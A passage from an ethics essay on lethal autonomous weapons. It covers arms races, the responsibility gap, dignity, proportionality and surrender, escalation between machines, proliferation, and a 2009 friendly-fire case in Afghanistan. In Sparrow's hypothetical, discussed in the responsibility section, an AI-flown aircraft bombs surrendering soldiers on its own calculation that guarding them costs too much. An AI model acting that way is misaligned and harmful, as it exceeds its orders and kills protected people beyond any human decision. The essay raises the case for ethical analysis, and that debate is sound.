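An army probably has ways to defeat autonomous weapons besides using its own. It can hide from their sensors, build decoys, or bomb the factories and launch sites. It may well need automatic guns against a large swarm, but those guns would destroy machines rather than people, so a rival's swarm is a much better reason to automate air defence than to let drones hunt infantry.

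Acting on the argument can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose two countries would both prefer that neither had these weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. Both will build them, and neither will gain an advantage. An agreement could prevent this if each country could detect cheating, but that is hard when a software update can turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous one. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) cites the 1997 landmine ban as evidence that states can agree to give up a weapon. The ban is a weak precedent here because the largest military powers did not join it.

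### Who answers for a wrongful death

The most discussed philosophical objection is Sparrow's:

1. A war can be fought justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. An autonomous weapon can make choices that its designers and commander neither predict nor control, so it would be unfair to blame them.
3. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
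4. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI is functioning normally and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. No officer ordered the attack, and the AI's designers could not foresee it because they built the AI to learn from experience. Sparrow compares the AI to a child soldier, who can act independently but is not mature enough to deserve full blame.

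Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and few people would doubt that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a weapon to a person or machine that lacks the competence to use it properly is at least negligent.

This reply holds for any weapon that exists today. Sparrow's argument depends on a machine having aims and reasons of its own, but Arkin explains that roboticists do not use "autonomy" to mean free will, as philosophers do. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that the weapons that existed then were comparable to artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray.

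A narrower gap in responsibility remains. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, any deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think a well-made weapon could likewise kill a civilian without anyone deserving blame. They would allow such a weapon only if it exposed the enemy country's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and its makers had reduced that risk as far as technology permits.

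They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why it matters who bears the risk. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. The possible policies include these:

| Policy | Expected deaths | Who is worse off than before? |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 | Nobody |
| Almost eliminate the risk for 19 million, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 | One million people |
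| Eliminate the risk for ten million and halve it for the others | 10 | Nobody |

The policy with 11 deaths is unfair despite its low total, because it sacrifices some people's safety for others'. Simpson and Müller argue that good autonomous weapons would resemble the last policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no danger and the enemy's civilians would face less than before. Their argument is convincing if the war would have happened anyway. But if the weapons led a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, the civilians' risk would rise from almost nothing.

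Armies could also decide in advance who will answer for a weapon. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. The bereaved would then have a person to hold to account, though the promise would mean little if that person never faced any consequences. It would also be hard to enforce in a criminal court, since commanders are normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it.

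Heyns suggested to the UN Human Rights Council that armies could record what autonomous weapons do and review the footage after every lethal use. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* points out that learning systems can be opaque even to the people who make them, so a recording might not explain the machine's choice. But an army is still responsible for fielding a machine it cannot explain.

### Dignity and death by algorithm

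Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro object to the killing of people by machines even when the machines make no mistakes:

1. Everyone, including an enemy soldier, is entitled to have a decision to kill them made by someone who understands the value of a life.
2. A machine does not understand this.
3. So a machine that selects a person to kill wrongs that person, even if the attack is accurate and otherwise lawful.

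Heyns objected in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" (quoted in JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). He added that the victim has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Asaro argues that the law of war was written for human beings and requires them to deliberate, so a state that automates the decision to kill has not followed the law, whatever the result.

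But armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. A gunner firing at a wood 20 kilometres away does not know who is in it. Heyns acknowledges that the law lets commanders target soldiers as members of a category. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) took up a similar objection, that these weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. A published reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that the supposed difference from accepted weapons is an illusion.

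*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) reviews several other critics who doubt that the concept of dignity is clear enough to support a ban. Dieter Birnbacher does not think death by machine is humiliating in itself, though he accepts that living under unpredictable weapons could cause enough dread to violate dignity. Piloted drones can cause such dread too. Ariadna Pop notes that one common account bases dignity on people's ability to make their own choices, and on that account any force that interferes with this ability violates dignity.

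A gunner who shells a wood chooses the place, and chance determines who dies there, but a machine released to look for men selects a particular man because he matches a stored pattern. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation" (Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*). Many people find it worse than shelling, and their view is not obviously irrational.

But accepting this objection could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a battle and machines only 50. Heyns would still forbid full autonomy, so he would have to justify the additional 50 deaths to the families. Asaro draws an analogy with the courts, arguing that we would not let a computer convict people even if it made fewer mistakes than a jury. The analogy works well for policing, or for the killing of a named suspect far from any battle, but less well for combat, where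 soldiers never receive anything like a trial.

*Crimes of Dispassion* extends the objection to the people who use the weapons, arguing that authorisation and routine already make killing easier and that autonomous weapons strengthen both effects. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, so researchers could test it without agreeing on what dignity means. Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, which seems wise.

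### Proportionality and surrender

A more practical objection starts from what the law requires of an attacker:

1. Attackers must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
2. Both duties require an understanding of the situation that machines lack.
3. So a machine that attacks without human judgement will sometimes break the law.

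Part of weighing civilian harm against military advantage is easy to automate. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes between an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. In the easy problem, software chooses the bomb and angle of attack that will harm the fewest children near a school. In the hard one, somebody must decide whether the target is worth attacking at all with a school beside it. That decision depends on the state of the war, since a vital bridge may become worthless within a day once the enemy has retreated across it.

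Even recognising a lawful human target can be difficult. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro sets out the Red Cross's three tests for this. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be intended to help one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots at a looter during a battle may meet the first two tests but not the third. An autonomous weapon that detected the gun with a camera would still have to infer the shopkeeper's purpose.

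The claim that machines lack such understanding is weaker than it was in 2012, when Asaro wrote that no known computer system could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and learn from them. Language models can now argue both sides of a legal question, often well. It is less clear that they can do so reliably from a drone's video, in seconds, while an enemy tries to deceive them, and their inconsistent answers about nuclear crises are a reason to doubt it.

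A commander can settle the question of proportionality in advance by choosing an empty place, as the commander of the desert swarm did, and Heyns attributes that judgement to the commander rather than the machine. But a commander can't know in advance when soldiers will surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers were able to surrender to an American drone because people were watching through its camera. A drone that hunts soldiers without human supervision would have to recognise a surrender and respond to it.

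### Escalation between machines

Even weapons that each work as intended could be dangerous together:

1. Opposing autonomous systems may react to each other faster than people can follow.
2. Neither side can test its system against the other's secret software, so neither can predict what the two will do.
3. A minor incident could therefore become a battle before any leader has decided to fight.

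If each side answered every shot with two more three seconds later, a single shot would lead to a volley of 1,024 within half a minute. Asaro compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered quickly, helped by a five-second trading pause, and exchanges cancelled many of the trades. Two hostile armies have no equivalent body to pause the fighting, and deaths cannot be reversed.

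The danger depends on what the systems may do in response to an attack. A system that fires back at the launcher gives the other side's software a new attack to respond to, while a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles does not. Designers could limit automatic responses to interception and require a person to approve any counter-attack, which would remove most of the risk with little loss of speed.

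One form of escalation would remain even without errors. Sharkey reports an argument by Guglielmo Tamburrini that swarms might be able to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate. In a crisis, both sides would then have a reason to strike first, and more reliable swarms would make this worse.

### Easier wars and wider spread

The last objection concerns governments rather than weapons:

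1. Fear of losing their own soldiers makes governments reluctant to go to war.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce those losses.
3. So governments will fight more often, and more people may die in total even if each war kills fewer.

Nobody knows how autonomous weapons would change the number of wars or the deaths in each one. If they halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half.

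The first two steps apply equally to piloted drones, bombers and body armour, and few people want soldiers to be in more danger so that politicians will be more careful. Heyns anticipated this reply in his report for the UN Human Rights Council, arguing that reducing soldiers' risk is different from removing one side from danger altogether, which turns war into one-sided killing. He also warned that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack civilians instead. But such a complete advantage would probably not last, because other countries would copy the weapons.

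One danger of autonomous weapons is that they are easy to copy. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which needs rare materials, a small autonomous drone can be built from commercial parts and software that anyone can duplicate once it leaks. Armed groups could use a crude version that makes no attempt to spare civilians. This is a good reason to control exports and protect the software, though one country's restraint will not keep the parts off the market.

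Heyns also raised the possibility that rulers could use autonomous weapons to crush protests. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas machines would not refuse and do not stage coups.

### Which objections better technology could remove

The Red Cross distinguishes objections based on the limits of technology from ethical ones that hold whatever machines can do, as The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains. Some objections fit neither group neatly, because new rules would help more than new machines, or because better machines would make the problem worse:

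| Objection | Could better technology remove it? | Does it apply to shooting down missiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines misjudge proportionality or surrender | Largely, though someone must still decide what a target is worth | Rarely, except where debris may fall on people |
| Nobody is responsible | No, but rules on who answers for a weapon mostly could | Only when the system hits the wrong thing |
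| Machine killing denies dignity | No | No |
| Systems escalate too fast | Partly, and limits on automatic replies would help more | Hardly, if the system only intercepts |
| Wars become easier and weapons spread | No, cheaper and better weapons would make it worse | Slightly, since a good shield may make a government bolder |

All five arguments apply to attacks on people. The dignity argument and Arkin's apply only to such attacks, because missiles have no dignity or rights. That leaves a strong case for automatic missile defence and a much weaker one for machines that hunt people. The distinction is imperfect because a defensive system can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did in 2003. Crews therefore need reliable information about friendly and civilian aircraft before they switch the system to automatic.

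An attack on a crewed tank lies between these cases. The machine selects a vehicle rather than a person, which weakens the dignity objection, but the attack will still kill the crew, who may try to surrender first.

### A Ranger platoon's mistake in 2009

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case that is awkward for both sides. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

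Ramos now argues against removing people from lethal decisions in close ground combat. He thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler, but that software cannot infer people's intentions in a street full of rubble and civilians. He also accepts that AI might have prevented his mistake by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

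Ramos's three sources agreed, but none of them showed who was moving. The radio messages suggested that enemies were somewhere nearby, and the snipers and machine-gunners established that somebody was moving. Rangers move too, so a second report of movement did almost nothing to identify who it was. Ramos needed to know where all the other Rangers were, and to realise that he could not learn this from his evidence. A radio call to the neighbouring platoons might have been enough, if he had thought he could spare the time.

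A machine would have needed the same positions, and they would have had to be very recent, because a soldier climbing at three kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in five minutes. With accurate positions, the check is simple geometry, and a computer would do it better than a man who had been fighting for twenty hours. Without them, a machine given the same three reports would probably have fired too. A machine would also have needed a rule for what to do when it received no beacon signal, since a Ranger whose beacon has failed is hard to distinguish from an enemy who never had one.

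So the case supports having a machine that can warn against a shot. It does not show that people judge better than machines, since Ramos got it wrong despite having experienced soldiers, air support and good communications. A warning that a friendly patrol might be on that slope would have left the choice with him and given him a reason to make the call. Letting the machine block the shot would be riskier, because a rule against firing within 250 metres of any Ranger could leave the platoon defenceless when enemies are close by.

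A weapon acting alone would also have needed some way to learn that it was wrong. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call, and he understood at once what it meant. He told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility. An officer who had sent an armed robot up the ridge could have said the same, and Simpson and Müller would hold him responsible. But he might have found it harder to say what he should have done differently.
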